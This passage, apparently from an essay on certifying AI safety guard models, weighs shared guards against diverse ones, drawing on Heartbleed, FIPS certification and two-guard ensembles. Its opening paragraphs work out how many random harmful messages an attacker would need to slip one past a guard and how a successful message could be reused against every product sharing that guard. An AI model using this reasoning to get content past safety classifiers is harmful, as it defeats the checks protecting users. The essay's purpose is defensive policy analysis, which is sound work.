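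The attacker may not need a special trick. By the same calculation the regulator uses, if a guard misses exactly 1% of harmful messages, someone who sends 299 random ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. ExampleGuard misses 4% in English, so 74 attempts would give the same chance. The attacker could then try the successful message on every product that uses the same guard.

Geer made the same point about software in his Lawfare essay on Heartbleed. He argued that engineers can calculate when metal will wear out, but not when a product will fail if intelligent opponents are trying to break it. He wrote, "Errors are statistical while exploitation is not." The attack test in the draft certificate is meant to fill this gap, but it shows only what two people found in 80 hours, and another team might find nine different ways past the guard.

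### The case for a few shared components

The cost of testing on this scale is a strong reason to share a guard. If it cost $10 to write and check each of the 21,528 harmful messages, a test set would cost about $215,000. Few start-ups could pay that, but 200 companies using the same guard could split the bill for just under $1,100 each. Sharing would help small organisations most. Surman and Bdeir argue in *Open source AI safety for everyone* that many start-ups, non-profits and governments lack the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. Without a shared guard, these organisations may have none.

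A common test also lets buyers compare products. When *Exstill* ran several guards on the same English messages, Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 points lower than a model one-third its size, on a 100-point scale that combines missed harm and false alarms. Size would have been a poor guide for a buyer choosing between the two. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) similarly argues that, in international trade, certification by accredited third parties would let governments with different rules trust the same evidence.

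The maker of a shared guard can also repair it once for everyone. After Heartbleed, this worked well for large websites but badly for embedded devices. ROOST praises gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This protects users from a supplier that later wants to withdraw it, but nobody can recall a copy with a dangerous flaw.

### The case for diversity

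Diversity could limit the damage from a single successful attack, as in the model with 1,000 operators. It may also be easier to achieve with guards than with TLS libraries, because tools like Mozilla's let a developer change guards without rewriting the product. A company whose guard has failed could switch to another within hours.

A company can send each message through two different guard models and block it if either flags it. If each guard misses 5% of harmful messages and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25%. Adding a second TLS library to a server would not have given similar protection against Heartbleed, because an attacker could choose whichever library was flawed.

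Using two guards also causes more false alarms. If each guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, again independently, the pair blocks almost 4%. The gain is also smaller if the guards tend to miss the same messages. If one percentage point of each guard's 5% miss rate comes from messages that defeat both, the pair misses about 1.2%. That is nearly five times the figure for independent guards but still much better than one guard alone.

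Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so shared blind spots are likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company uses one AI model to write software, defend it and test it. A flaw that the model tends to miss can then get through all three stages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises a similar concern about many organisations relying on one AI defender, but suggests that instructing AI systems to vary their methods might be enough to reduce the risk. That would be easy to do, but it cannot remove a weakness that the model has under all of the instructions.

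Certification could reduce the diversity of guards even if every certificate were accurate. Each new guard would need its own expensive test, while another customer could adopt an already certified one at no extra cost. Vendors faced the same choice with FIPS modules, and many chose the one that was already certified. The effect might be weaker for guards, because a certificate tied to one policy and two chatbots would be useful to far fewer customers than OpenSSL's was.
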